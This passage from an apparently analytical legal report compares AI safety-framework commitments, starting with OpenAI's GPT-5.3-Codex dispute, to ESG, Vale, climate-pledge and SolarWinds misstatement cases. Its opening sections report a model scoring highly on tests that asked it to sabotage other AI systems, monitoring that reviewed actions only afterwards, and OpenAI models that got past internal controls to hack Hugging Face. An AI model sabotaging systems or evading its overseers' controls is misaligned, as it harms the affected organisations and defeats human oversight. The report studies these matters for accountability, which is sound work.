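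However, OpenAI itself wrote in the cybersecurity part of the system card that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

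Mowshowitz also accuses OpenAI of a double standard, because it treated the model as High in cybersecurity when it could not rule that level out, but accepted a lack of evidence as good enough for autonomy. The criticism is fair as a matter of safety, because a company without a good test for an ability may well fail to find evidence of it. It is less persuasive as proof of a breach, because the framework classes long-range autonomy as a subject for further research, sets no High threshold for it, and has no general rule that OpenAI must treat an ability as present if it cannot rule it out.

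OpenAI did have some protection against a misaligned model. For five months it had been monitoring how its staff used its coding models. But it reviewed the models' actions after they happened, and it conceded that the monitoring did not prevent harm well enough to support a safeguards report for internal use. It did say the monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment.

The AI testing group Apollo Research also found low rates of covert deception in GPT-5.3-Codex. But the model scored 0.88 out of 1 on tests that asked it to sabotage other AI systems, against 0.66 for its predecessor. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do. The tasks were short and the model was following instructions, so the results are weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. They do make it riskier to rely on the model's supposed lack of autonomy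 instead of on working safeguards. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's concession about its monitoring would damage its case, and its defence would depend mostly on its evidence about autonomy.

OpenAI's statements would be harder to challenge than its conduct. Brittney Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that the system card's introduction describes the High rating as activating the associated safeguards, while a much later passage explains why the misalignment safeguards were not required. A reader who stopped at the introduction could be misled. But OpenAI disclosed its position in the same document, which would support a good-faith defence.

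### What followed

No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known. California's attorney general filed a lawsuit in November, but it concerns the Hugging Face hack. Nobody with the authority to interpret the clause has ruled on what it meant. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model ships, so the developer's own reading applies at release.

The question soon applied to more than a specialised coding tool. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes that later model as the company's first general-purpose model with mitigations for High cyber capability. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether the company had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal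 use. The hack shows that the danger the clause addressed, a model getting past the controls on its activity inside the company, was real, though it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, because different models carried it out.

OpenAI had promised to make its intended meaning explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. The more important legal change came on 28 May, when OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53. Until then, the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate for the framework that SB 53 requires, and OpenAI's reported reply to the Midas Project had disputed what its wording meant, not its legal status.

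The new document describes its second tier of cyber capability in much the same words as the old High level, but it attaches no misalignment safeguards to that tier. It deals with misaligned models under a separate heading, loss of control, where OpenAI calls most of the tiers "exploratory". It covers internal use only "in some cases". If the Midas Project brought the same complaint under this document, it could no longer point to a specific safeguard that a High cyber rating requires, and would have to argue that OpenAI's precautions fell short of the "appropriate" mitigations OpenAI promises there.

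## ESG statements: investment funds and the Vale dam collapse

Some investors weigh environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors, such as pollution, working conditions and board independence, alongside financial results. In the late 2010s, fund managers competed for these investors by describing how carefully they researched each company before buying its shares. These descriptions resemble AI developers' promises, in their safety frameworks, to test each model before release. Customers can't watch either process, but anyone who obtains the fund manager's or developer's records can compare them with what it said.

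Between 2022 and 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with four fund managers whose records did not match their ESG statements. In 2022 it also sued Vale, a Brazilian mining company. Vale had told investors that all its dams held stability certificates before one collapsed and killed 270 people.

### Reviews that did not always happen

BNY Mellon Investment Adviser ran a group of mutual funds for which an affiliated firm picked the investments. A team at the affiliate reviewed companies' ESG practices and scored them from 1 to 10. From September 2018, the funds' prospectuses said the affiliate used these reviews to consider ESG risks "throughout the research process". According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of BNY Mellon Investment Adviser, Inc* (2022), one of the funds made 185 investments between January 2019 and March 2021, and 67 of them had no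 score at the time of investment, or within 30 days in the case of corporate bonds. Those 67 made up nearly a quarter of the fund's net assets.

The SEC found the prospectus misleading because a reasonable investor could have concluded that the team reviewed every investment, although the prospectus never said so. BNY Mellon was more explicit elsewhere, telling the funds' boards that the affiliate rated each company "prior to making any investment" and telling another investment firm that each security its analysts considered "must have an ESG quality review".

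These statements described a real process. The affiliate required reviews for nearly all investments in a separate group of funds, which it ran under stricter sustainability criteria. BNY Mellon described the other funds as if the same rule applied to them, and its compliance staff did not learn of the difference until March 2020. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by describing the tests on its flagship model in words that seem to cover its smaller models or the versions its staff use internally.

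The prospectus said that the affiliate carried out the reviews "in an effort to ensure" that it considered any material ESG issues. This hedge did not help BNY Mellon, because it qualified what the reviews would achieve, not whether they took place. Similarly, a developer that says it tests every model "in an effort to detect" dangerous capabilities admits only that its tests may miss something. A developer that says it tests models "where appropriate" is much better protected, because it has not claimed to test every model.

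BNY Mellon paid $1.5 million. The SEC did not have to prove scienter, because it relied mainly on the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Section 206(2) prohibits conduct that operates as a fraud on clients, and Rule 206(4)-8 prohibits misleading statements to a fund's investors. Simple negligence is enough to violate either. The SEC wrote in its order that BNY Mellon acted "willfully", but according to a footnote, this means only that the company knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

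### Punished for ignoring its own policy

A third provision, Rule 206(4)-7, requires investment advisers to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the act. The SEC charged Goldman Sachs Asset Management only under this rule, according to Peters & Peters' *SEC fines Goldman Sachs US$4 million for ESG compliance breaches*. For one investment product, the firm had no written policy on ESG research until June 2018, and it did not follow its policies consistently until February 2020. Staff were supposed to fill in a questionnaire about each company before selecting its securities, but the SEC (2022) found that they had completed many of them afterwards.

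The Goldman case is the closest of the fund cases to SB 53's duty to comply, because Goldman paid $4 million for failing to adopt and follow policies, and the SEC did not have to show that anyone had been misled. The late questionnaires are also relevant to AI developers. If a developer promises to finish its biological-weapons tests before releasing a model but finishes them a week after, it can truthfully say that it tested the model, yet it has still broken its promise.

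DWS, Deutsche Bank's asset manager, presented itself to clients as a leader in ESG. The SEC found that the company's US arm "failed to adequately implement certain provisions" of its global ESG policy, as quoted in JD Supra's *SEC Issues Record Penalty for ESG*. The ESG penalty was $19 million. News reports often give the figure as $25 million, which includes $6 million for a separate failure to set up an anti-money-laundering programme, as NAPA, an association of retirement-plan advisers, reported. The order did not allege material misstatements in the funds' prospectuses, according to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Continues to Focus on ESG*, so a company can incur this kind of liability through its marketing even if its formal documents are accurate.

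The allegations against DWS became public in 2021, when Desiree Fixler, its former head of sustainability, said the company had exaggerated its use of ESG criteria. German police searched its offices the following year. In April 2025, prosecutors in Frankfurt fined DWS €25 million, partly for claiming to be an ESG "leader" and to have ESG in its "DNA". Most American judges would probably call those phrases puffery, so an AI company that sells in several countries can't assume that a slogan that is legally safe in California is safe elsewhere.

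Invesco made the mistake of putting a number on a vague idea. From 2020 to 2022 it told clients that between 70% and 94% of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated", as Newsfile's *SEC Charges Invesco Advisers for Making Misleading Statements About Supposed Investment Considerations* (2024) reports. Invesco had no written definition of the term, but the percentages were wrong on any sensible definition because they included large holdings in passive exchange-traded funds, which track an index and did not consider ESG factors.

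Simpson Thacher's *Invesco Settles ESG Greenwashing Violations* (2025) adds that senior staff in the group responsible for these funds had pointed out the problem, but Invesco changed nothing. Peters & Peters' *SEC fines Invesco Advisers US$17.5 million for Misleading Statements* reports that by late 2019 the company believed considering ESG factors was commercially important. That belief made it hard to dismiss the subject as unimportant to clients.

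| Fund manager | Period at issue | Charged over misleading statements | Charged over written policies | ESG penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNY Mellon | 2018–2021 | Yes | Yes | $1.5 million |
| Goldman Sachs | 2017–2020 | No | Yes | $4 million |
| DWS | 2018–2021 | Yes | Yes | $19 million |
| Invesco | 2020–2022 | Yes | Yes | $17.5 million |

Whether these sums deter anyone depends on how much the statements were worth to the firms that made them. BNY Mellon's funds held about $5.3 billion. At an illustrative fee of 0.5% a year, they would have earned about $80 million over three years. The ESG wording would then have paid for the $1.5 million penalty if it had attracted or kept 2% of the funds' assets. That seems quite possible, even though most investors presumably had other reasons to buy. SB 53's cap on fines is in the same range, but the companies it covers have far more revenue at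 stake.

The SEC had a large advantage over California's attorney general because investment advisers must keep detailed records, which the SEC can examine without first suspecting wrongdoing. A count such as 67 out of 185 requires records on every investment. SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections of this kind.

### Vale's stability certificates

Vale's statements are a much closer parallel to an AI company's claims about catastrophic risk than the fund cases are, because they concerned the chance that a dam would fail and kill people. The fund cases involved no physical harm. The death toll at Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, was more than five times the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

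The dam held back tailings, the wet waste left after a mine processes its ore. In January 2019 it burst, and the waste crushed a company dining hall, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims* (2022). Brazilian rules required mining companies to obtain regular declarations from auditors that such dams were stable, and Vale had relied on these declarations in its sustainability reports. According to the SEC (2022), Vale assured investors that 100% of its dams had certificates of stability and that it followed the "strictest international practices" in judging their safety.

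The first of these claims was literally true, since the Brumadinho dam did have a certificate. The SEC alleged that Vale had obtained it fraudulently and so deceived readers who took it as evidence that the dam was sound. This makes the claim a good example of a half-truth, because a company that cites an outside expert's approval also implies that the expert was free to withhold it.

The second claim sounds more like puffery, but it referred to international practices, which gave investigators an outside benchmark to compare with the facts. The SEC alleged that Vale had known for years that the dam did not meet internationally recognised safety standards. An AI developer that claims in its framework to follow a particular standard takes a similar risk.

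The complaint alleged that Vale obtained the certificates by using laboratory data it knew to be unreliable and hiding important information from its auditors. It also alleged that Vale removed auditors and firms who threatened its ability to obtain the declarations, as quoted in a case record at NYU SEED, a database of securities enforcement actions.

Brazilian investigators reconstructed how Vale obtained one set of stability certificates. Engineers express a dam's stability as a factor of safety, which is the strength of the structure divided by the forces acting on it, so a dam with a factor below 1 should fail. Experts advising Vale had recommended a minimum of 1.3 against the kind of sudden failure that later occurred. Potamos, a Brazilian consultancy, calculated a factor of about 1.06. After Vale disputed the method, the German company TÜV SÜD took over the assessment. It calculated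 1.09 but declared the dam stable in June and September 2018. In May 2018, one of its engineers had written in an email that the dam would probably not pass and that he expected Vale to press the firm to sign anyway. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

The tests seem to have worked reasonably well. They produced a worrying number, and the failure came when people had to decide whether it was acceptable. Safety frameworks contain the same step, when a developer decides whether its safeguards reduce a risk "sufficiently". An outside auditor is a weak check on that decision if the developer can replace the auditor.

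### A settlement after the harm

The SEC alleged that Vale had committed fraud by "intentionally concealing the risks" of a dam collapse, according to Claims Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Dam Claims* (2022). Vale denied this and promised to defend itself vigorously. Shearman & Sterling's *Brazilian Mining Company To Pay $55.9 Million To Settle SEC Charges* (2023) reports that Vale settled eleven months later without admitting or denying the findings.

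According to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023), Vale agreed, subject to court approval, to pay a $25 million civil penalty and $30.9 million in disgorgement and interest. Disgorgement is the repayment of what a company gained by its wrongdoing. If Vale gained roughly $30.9 million, a total bill of $55.9 million would deter a purely self-interested company only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 55%. The true gain may have been larger, since Vale raised more than $1 billion in US debt markets during the alleged deception and put off the cost of making the dam safe.

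Vale lost far more in other ways than it did in the SEC settlement. Its market value fell by more than $4 billion after the collapse, and in 2021 it agreed to pay 37.7 billion reais, then about $7 billion, to repair the damage in Minas Gerais. It would have owed that money for the dam's failure even if it had told investors nothing about stability. The SEC settlement was less than 1% of the repair agreement. In a catastrophe, then, liability for misleading statements may be a minor part of what a company pays. Such liability would matter most as a warning before anyone is hurt, while the other liabilities are still hypothetical.

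It provided no warning in this case. The SEC sued more than three years after the collapse, with help from Brazilian prosecutors and regulators. Until the dam burst, an outsider checking its safety would have found a valid-looking certificate. A shareholder who suspected the dam was unsafe would have had little evidence, and no fall in the share price to sue over.

The case did at least settle in practice how the SEC treats ESG disclosures. Mark Cave, an SEC enforcement official, said the agency would treat misrepresentations in them "just as they would for any other material misrepresentations". Companies had often regarded sustainability reports as public relations, separate from the formal filings that worried their securities lawyers. If an AI developer has sold shares or bonds to the public, the SEC could probably take the same view of a safety framework on its website.

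### Codes of conduct and compliance policies

Investors have done much worse when suing over general statements of good intentions. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued after the US government barred Cigna, a health insurer, from enrolling new customers in its Medicare plans because of serious compliance failures. Cigna had written in its annual reports that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements", and had stressed integrity in its code of ethics. The federal appeals court in New York called these statements "tentative and generic" and upheld the dismissal of the case. It also noted that Cigna had described the rules as complex and changing, which suggested more caution than confidence about its compliance.

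The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reached the same result in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). Hewlett-Packard had promoted its ethics code heavily after a scandal in which its investigators spied on journalists and directors. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after the company concluded that he had broken the code, in part by submitting inaccurate expense reports. Shareholders argued that the company had misled them by publicising standards that its leader was violating. The court held that an ethics code is "inherently aspirational". It sets standards for employees' behaviour and is not a claim that they all meet them. If it were, almost any misconduct inside a company could become securities fraud.

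SEC rules require public companies to disclose whether they have an ethics code, and the judges thought it made little sense to treat a document published under such a requirement as a material assurance to investors. This part of the court's reasoning could help an AI developer in a shareholder lawsuit. The developer could argue that it published its framework because California's SB 53 required it to.

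But the argument is weaker for a safety framework than for an ethics code, because a framework describes what the company itself will do, while a code sets standards for thousands of individuals whom the company can't fully control. Investors also have better reason to assume that a developer complies with its framework, since SB 53 requires it to. And the argument would be irrelevant if the attorney general sued under SB 53 for failure to comply, because that case wouldn't depend on whether investors relied on the framework.

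In *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014), a little detail was enough for the court that decided the Cigna case to reach the opposite result. JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker, told investors that it had installed pollution-control equipment and had environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day. It didn't promise perfect compliance with environmental law. But the equipment was allegedly failing to prevent serious pollution at the time, and the court held that investors could sue because the description reassured them that the company had the problem under control. In the Cigna case, the judges said Cigna's statements lacked this level of detail.

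Even a code of conduct can sometimes be actionable. Pomerantz's *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud* describes a case in which a New York judge rejected Signet Jewelers' argument that the Cigna decision protected the statements about harassment in its codes. Pomerantz represents investors, so it has an interest in reading Cigna narrowly. Still, Signet later settled for $240 million, far more than any of the SEC's penalties in the ESG cases.

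### Where the line falls

A company is most exposed legally when it describes something it does in enough detail for someone to check the description against a record. Records could show whether BNY Mellon's analysts had scored a company before the fund bought its shares. Cigna's claim to have "policies and procedures" was true however badly they worked. If an AI developer says "we have established processes to manage catastrophic risk," its wording is close to Cigna's, while "an outside laboratory tests every model before release" is close to what BNY Mellon told other investment firms. This gives companies a reason to be vague, at least if they worry more about lawsuits than about whether their customers believe them.

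But the wording doesn't explain the whole difference. The investors in the Cigna and Hewlett-Packard cases sued for securities fraud, which requires scienter, and had to persuade a judge that their complaint could succeed. The SEC only had to show that the fund managers were negligent, and no judge tested its reasoning. BNY Mellon might have had a reasonable argument that few investors cared whether every holding had a score, since the funds had no specific mandate to follow ESG principles. It may have settled for $1.5 million because litigating would have cost more.

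For the same reason, these settlements do not set precedents. BNY Mellon's order states that its findings do not bind any other person or entity. Such orders can still change behaviour, because corporate lawyers study them closely and warn their clients accordingly. But an AI company that took a similar case to trial could argue that the SEC was wrong in the earlier ones.

The SEC's interest in ESG has also depended on who runs the agency. It set up a climate and ESG task force in March 2021, under a Democratic administration, and Claims Journal linked the suit against Vale to a crackdown promised by the agency's Democratic leaders. Crowell & Moring's *SEC ESG Enforcement Is Still Alive* (2024) reported that the task force was gone by the time of the Invesco settlement in November 2024, but took the case as a sign that enforcement would continue. After the change of administration, the SEC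 voted in March 2025 to stop defending its climate-disclosure rule in court.

When the SEC loses interest in enforcement, investors can't easily take its place. The Supreme Court held in *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979) that they cannot sue for damages under section 206, the provision that let the SEC act against the fund managers without proving scienter. Enforcement of SB 53's penalties likewise depends on the priorities of one elected official, the attorney general.

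## Climate pledges: Exxon, JBS, KLM and TotalEnergies

The cases against the fund managers and Vale concerned descriptions of what they were already doing. Most clauses in a safety framework describe what a developer will do later, often only if a model reaches a level of capability that no model has reached yet. Climate pledges are similarly hard to test when they are made. If a company promises net zero by 2050, meaning that it will then add no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than it removes, nobody can show for decades that it has failed. Courts have had to decide what people can take such a promise to mean now.

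In the four leading cases, New York's attorney general sued Exxon and the meat company JBS, and campaign groups sued the airline KLM and the oil company TotalEnergies.

### Exxon's two carbon costs

For years, Exxon told investors that it planned for future climate regulation by assuming a price on carbon emissions. New York sued in 2018, alleging that Exxon told investors it assumed a price of up to $80 a ton in wealthy countries by 2040 but internally used as little as $40, or nothing. The state said this discrepancy had cost investors up to $1.6 billion (Carrier Management, 2019).

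Exxon replied that these were two different costs. The "proxy cost" estimated the effect of everything governments might do to discourage fossil fuels, from carbon taxes to fuel standards. Forecasters used it to predict how much oil and gas the world would buy, and so what price Exxon could expect. The "greenhouse gas cost" was what Exxon would have to pay for a particular project's emissions. Planners were to use the default values in an internal guide, which were generally lower than the proxy cost, unless they had better local information. Alberta, for example, taxed only part of a project's emissions, at a rate below the default.

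Suppose a project emits a million tons a year and the local government taxes a fifth of that at $30 a ton. Exxon would record an expense of $6 million a year. An investor who thought Exxon charged every project $80 a ton on all its emissions would expect $80 million. But Exxon would still have accounted for climate policy in another way, because the proxy cost would already have lowered its forecast of the project's revenue.

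After a twelve-day trial in 2019, Justice Barry Ostrager rejected the state's whole case. He found that Exxon had disclosed both costs, in a decision that Exxon's lawyer Anderson (2020) later sent to a federal appeals court. In a March 2014 report, Exxon described the proxy cost and said that its businesses had to include greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate" when seeking project funding. It gave no amounts for this second cost and said it did not publish the economic basis for its investment decisions. Ostrager rejected the claim that these statements led the public to think the two costs were equal.

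That finding is open to question. In a companion report published the same day, Exxon gave the $80 proxy figure and then referred to "this GHG cost", blurring the distinction it relied on at trial. In 2016 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told shareholders that the carbon price in its forecasts "gets put into all of our economic models". Rodger Reed of Wells Fargo, the only financial analyst whose testimony the state presented, had apparently made the mistake the state alleged. He had written that Exxon placed a proxy cost on all its future developments. Ostrager thought the mistake should not have affected Reed's view of the shares.

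The judge's finding that the statements were not material was better supported. No investor testified to having been misled. Reed read the 2014 reports about a year after they came out and did not recall learning anything new from them, and there was no evidence that the reports had raised the share price. The state's expert pointed out that the price fell in January 2016 after news that California was investigating Exxon. Ostrager answered that an investigation is bad news for a company whether or not it has done anything wrong. He concluded that no reasonable investor would act on speculative costs two or three decades away, for projects Exxon had not identified. According to White & Case (2019), Exxon had also argued that the state could not name one investment decision that the higher cost would have changed.

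Ostrager therefore judged Exxon by the impression it gave investors, not by whether its forecasts would prove right. New York lost even though its securities fraud statute, the Martin Act, did not require the state to prove scienter or reliance on the statements. The state did not appeal by the 10 January 2020 deadline, so the decision is final.

An AI developer would risk a similar complaint if it published one danger threshold and applied a looser one to some of its products. Shareholders might struggle to show that the difference mattered to them. California's attorney general could sue for breach of the framework without having to show that it mattered to shareholders. But if the developer had promised to apply the threshold "where appropriate", that phrase could help the developer, as it helped Exxon.

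### JBS: a target before a plan

JBS told American consumers that it would reach net zero by 2040. New York sued JBS's US subsidiary in February 2024. The complaint alleged that JBS had "no viable plan or factual basis" for reaching the target and was planning to increase production (quoted in Mon, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *JBS Settles NY AG Greenwashing Suit for $1.1 Million*). The state's investigation found that JBS had not yet calculated its total emissions, which would mean it did not know how large a cut it was promising.

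New York could make this argument before 2040 because a company that announces a target implies that it has some idea how to reach it. The announcement can therefore mislead people on the day it appears.

A New York trial judge dismissed the complaint in January 2025. Kelley Drye, the law firm that published the article by Mon and colleagues, gives two reasons for the ruling. First, JBS had taken steps towards its target, including spending millions of dollars on groundwork, working with experts on a plan and issuing a $1 billion bond linked to its climate goals. Second, the judge held that words such as "ambition" and "goal" are not a specific promise, so they are not actionable under New York's consumer protection statute.

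The first reason is not very convincing. If JBS was still working with experts on a plan, the state had a point when it said there wasn't one. But the ruling shows how little preparation may be enough to defeat a claim that a company has done nothing.

The judge allowed the state to amend its complaint, and the attorney general kept investigating, according to Venable's *New York AG Secures $1.1 Million Settlement with JBS Over Greenwashing*. In a November 2025 settlement, JBS agreed to put $1.1 million into climate-friendly farming in New York and to change its consumer marketing. Food Dive reports that JBS must call net zero by 2040 a "goal" and not a "commitment" or "pledge". If JBS tells consumers it is taking real action, it must say what the action is. The company must report to the attorney general every year for three years, according to Mighty Earth, an environmental group.

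The settlement ended New York's case, leaving nothing to appeal. The dispute over the pledge continued in a separate suit, which Mighty Earth had filed against JBS in Washington, D.C., a week earlier.

The judge considered JBS's wording and whether the company had begun to prepare. The settlement made the pledge more accurate mostly by weakening it, and none of the reported terms requires JBS to produce a plan for reaching net zero. If a regulator treated a safety framework the same way, "we will pause development" might become "our goal is to pause development". The new wording would be more honest if the developer had made no arrangements for a pause, but it would give the public less to hold the company to. Some companies have gone further and stopped talking about their climate goals.

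### KLM: a real plan, described too favourably

KLM did have a plan to cut its total carbon dioxide emissions by 12% between 2019 and 2030 through newer aircraft, alternative fuels and more efficient operations. The Science Based Targets initiative, a partnership of non-governmental organisations, had validated KLM's targets. FossielVrij, a Dutch campaign group, nevertheless challenged 19 of the airline's advertising claims, and the Amsterdam District Court (2024) found 15 of them misleading.

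The court said KLM could advertise both flying and its climate ambitions, as long as it was honest and concrete. It accepted that the airline was making real efforts to reach net zero by 2050 and did not fault it for having no plan to fly less. But KLM's measures were so far making only a marginal difference, and its advertisements painted "too rosy a picture" of them. The outside validation did not help, because KLM had not based any specific claims on it.

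Several claims failed because they were vague. A billboard at Amsterdam's airport showed a child on a swing and invited travellers to join KLM in "creating a more sustainable future". The Dutch court ruled against the billboard because it suggested an environmental benefit without saying what the benefit was or how flying with KLM would bring it about. An American judge might well have called the slogan puffery instead.

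In other cases KLM made a specific claim that got a present fact wrong or left out an important one. It listed paying for reforestation, a form of carbon offsetting, among the measures that would reduce its emissions. Planting trees does not change what an aircraft emits, though the trees may absorb carbon dioxide later. KLM also described the first passenger flight on synthetic kerosene as "an important milestone" without making clear that it was an experiment. No such flights had followed, and none were planned.

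KLM called sustainable aviation fuel "a promising solution", then explained lower down the page that it supplied less than 1% of the airline's fuel. The court thought this explanation was not enough to correct the misleading impression given by the opening. By that standard, the late explanation in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex might not have corrected the impression given by its introduction.

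The court cleared the other four claims. One was a table showing KLM's emissions since 2005 and its ambition for 2030, and FossielVrij had not shown that the table was wrong. Another addressed business customers, whom the consumer law does not cover. The remaining two contained nothing misleading about KLM or its flights.

KLM had already withdrawn the misleading advertisements, so the court refused to ban them or order corrections. It also refused to ban similar claims in future, because nobody could tell in advance which claims the ban would cover, and KLM might therefore avoid lawful statements. Companies have raised related free-speech objections to climate disclosure laws in the United States. The court ordered KLM to pay only FossielVrij's legal costs of €18,211.53. The Climate Litigation Database's *FossielVrij NL v. KLM* lists the case as decided and shows no later ruling.

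### TotalEnergies: an undisclosed definition

In 2021, the French oil company Total renamed itself TotalEnergies and announced its ambition to reach carbon neutrality by 2050, "together with society". Three environmental groups challenged 44 of its communications. In October 2025, the Paris Judicial Court (2025) found three of them misleading, all from the website where the company sells gas and electricity to French households.

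TotalEnergies argued that an ambition is only an aspiration. The court replied that "ambition" and "commitment" mean the same thing to a consumer. Nine months earlier, the judge in the JBS case had reached the opposite conclusion about the word "ambition".

The company also said that its plan was realistic, had published indicators and outside verification, and allowed for new oil and gas projects. The court declined to judge whether the plan would work, and considered what a customer would understand by the claim. Because carbon neutrality is a scientific idea associated with the Paris Agreement, a customer would assume that TotalEnergies was following the scientific recommendations for meeting the agreement's goals. The court cited, among others, the International Energy Agency's 2021 scenario for reaching net zero, which ruled out investment in new oil and gas fields beyond projects already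 committed. TotalEnergies was following its own scenario, which departed from these recommendations, and had not told its customers.

The claim was therefore close to a half-truth. The company may sincerely have had the ambition, but it didn't tell customers that it meant something different by "carbon neutrality" from what they were likely to think. The court penalised it for not telling consumers about the gap between its claims and its fossil fuel investments. World Law Group's *TotalEnergies Ruling Signals Rising Legal Risk for Climate Claims and ESG Messaging* (2026) says, less precisely, that the court penalised the gap itself.

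The court did not find against most of the other 41 communications because they either did not contain the disputed claims or were not directly connected with selling to consumers. European consumer law does not apply to messages aimed mainly at investors, such as annual reports. It also did not cover posts about the company's new name and strategy. A company can't rely entirely on this distinction, since the judges said a message on a corporate website could still count as marketing. Osborne Clarke's *Communication on carbon neutrality ambitions Challenges and risk* (2025) makes the same point.

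Commentators have described the result differently. Jones Day, which defended the company, stresses in *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025) how few of the 44 communications were misleading. Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025) emphasises that no court had previously found a big oil and gas producer liable for greenwashing its climate plans. Both are accurate, but the finding of liability will probably matter more to other companies than the number of misleading communications.

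The court ordered TotalEnergies to remove the one misleading statement still online within a month or pay €10,000 for each day of delay, for up to 180 days. The company also had to display a link to the decision on its sales website for 180 days. It had to pay €8,000 to each of the three groups and €15,000 towards their legal costs, or €39,000 in all. The court refused to make it attach climate warnings to future advertisements.

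Peters & Peters' *Total Energies found to have engaged in misleading commercial practices* lists the case as closed, which does not rule out an appeal. The court made every part of its ruling enforceable during any appeal except the order to display the link.

### Investors in New York, consumers in Europe

The two European courts were much readier to assume that a claim had influenced people. The state's case against Exxon suffered badly because no investor said they had been misled. In Paris, TotalEnergies produced a survey showing that price was decisive in French consumers' choice of energy. The court still held that the climate claims had distorted consumers' behaviour, because environmental qualities increasingly affect their choices, though it cited little evidence for this. An AI developer could similarly argue that people choose a chatbot for its price and abilities, but a European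 court might not be persuaded.

The burden of proof differed too. New York had to prove that Exxon's statements were misleading, whereas Dutch law required KLM to prove that its information was correct. In Europe, the campaign groups could also sue without waiting for a public official to act.

But the European penalties were tiny. New York's lawsuit sought up to $1.6 billion from Exxon, while KLM and TotalEnergies together had to pay less than €60,000, apart from any fines for delay. In the earlier formula, European consumer law raises p, the chance that someone establishes a breach, but barely raises L, the resulting loss, unless the publicity drives customers away.

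The difference between investors and consumers doesn't fully explain the contrast, because the JBS case also concerned consumers and the soft wording of the pledge protected the company. Differences between American and European law, and between individual judges, probably matter too.

European law has since become more explicit about plans. Directive 2024/825, which the Paris court quoted, bans claims about future environmental performance unless the company has made clear, public and verifiable commitments, set out in a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets and deadlines. An independent expert must check the plan regularly and make the findings available to consumers. Under these rules, New York's allegations against JBS would have been much harder to dismiss.

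The directive's rule on future performance covers only environmental claims, so it does not apply to a promise about AI safety. But the older European rules cover misleading statements about a product's risks, and the French provision used against TotalEnergies covers the scope of an advertiser's commitments in general. If a developer promised on its French subscription page never to release a model with unacceptable risks, a consumer group could use the TotalEnergies judgment against it. A safety framework on a corporate website would be harder to challenge, because the developer could say it wrote the document for regulators and not to sell subscriptions.

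### A missed goal, a missing plan and a false fact

None of the four cases tested what happens when a company misses its goal, because the deadlines were still years away. In principle, missing a goal is seldom grounds for a claim under laws against misleading statements. A company that sincerely meant to reach a goal, and had reason to think it could, did not mislead anyone by announcing it. Missing the goal may lead investigators to look for evidence that the company never meant to reach it, but does not prove that.

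Announcing a goal without a plan may be misleading from the start. The American evidence for this is fairly weak, since New York lost its first attempt against JBS and then settled. The European evidence is stronger, because KLM and TotalEnergies lost even though they had plans. A false statement about the present is the easiest of the three to challenge anywhere, if it is material.

The table applies these distinctions to a developer covered by SB 53, assuming that each statement appears in its safety framework.

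| Problem | Example | Laws against misleading statements | SB 53's duty to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed goal | "We aim to finish testing before release." Testing overruns despite real effort. | Seldom actionable | Probably no breach |
| Missing plan | "Safeguards will be ready before any model reaches our highest risk level." Nobody is developing them. | Can be actionable, depending on the wording and the court | Probably no breach until a model reaches that level |
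| False present fact | "An outside laboratory tests every model." It tested half of them. | Actionable if material | Probably a breach as well |

Under SB 53, the attorney general could punish a developer for missing a goal much more easily if its framework said "we will finish testing before release". Changing "will" to "aim to" would remove most of that advantage.

The best evidence that a developer had no plan for keeping a promise would date from when it made the promise. If it promised to halt training if a model became too dangerous, investigators could ask who had the authority to order the halt, which warning signs that person would see, and whether anyone had worked out how to secure the model afterwards. JBS defeated New York's first complaint partly by pointing to money spent and experts hired, so a developer with a budget and a few staff working on these questions might have a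 reasonable defence even if their work was far from finished.

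## Cybersecurity assurances: SolarWinds and the broken-promise cases

In the climate cases, a false statement about the present was easier to challenge than a distant goal. SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software, published a "Security Statement" on its website describing its current practices for limiting access to its systems, setting passwords, monitoring its network and developing its software. The page was mainly for customers, who wanted to know about security before they bought. Like an AI developer's safety framework, it covered practices that readers could not observe.

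Russian hackers inserted malicious code into a software update that SolarWinds sent to its customers. They used the code to break into dozens of companies and at least nine government agencies before the breach became known in December 2020, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices* reports.

In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud (SEC, 2023). It alleged that they had misled investors about the company's security since at least October 2018, when SolarWinds listed its shares. Much of the evidence came from the company's own staff. In 2018, an engineer warned that an attacker who exploited the remote-access system "can basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". Brown wrote in a presentation that "[a]ccess and privilege to critical systems/data is inappropriate".

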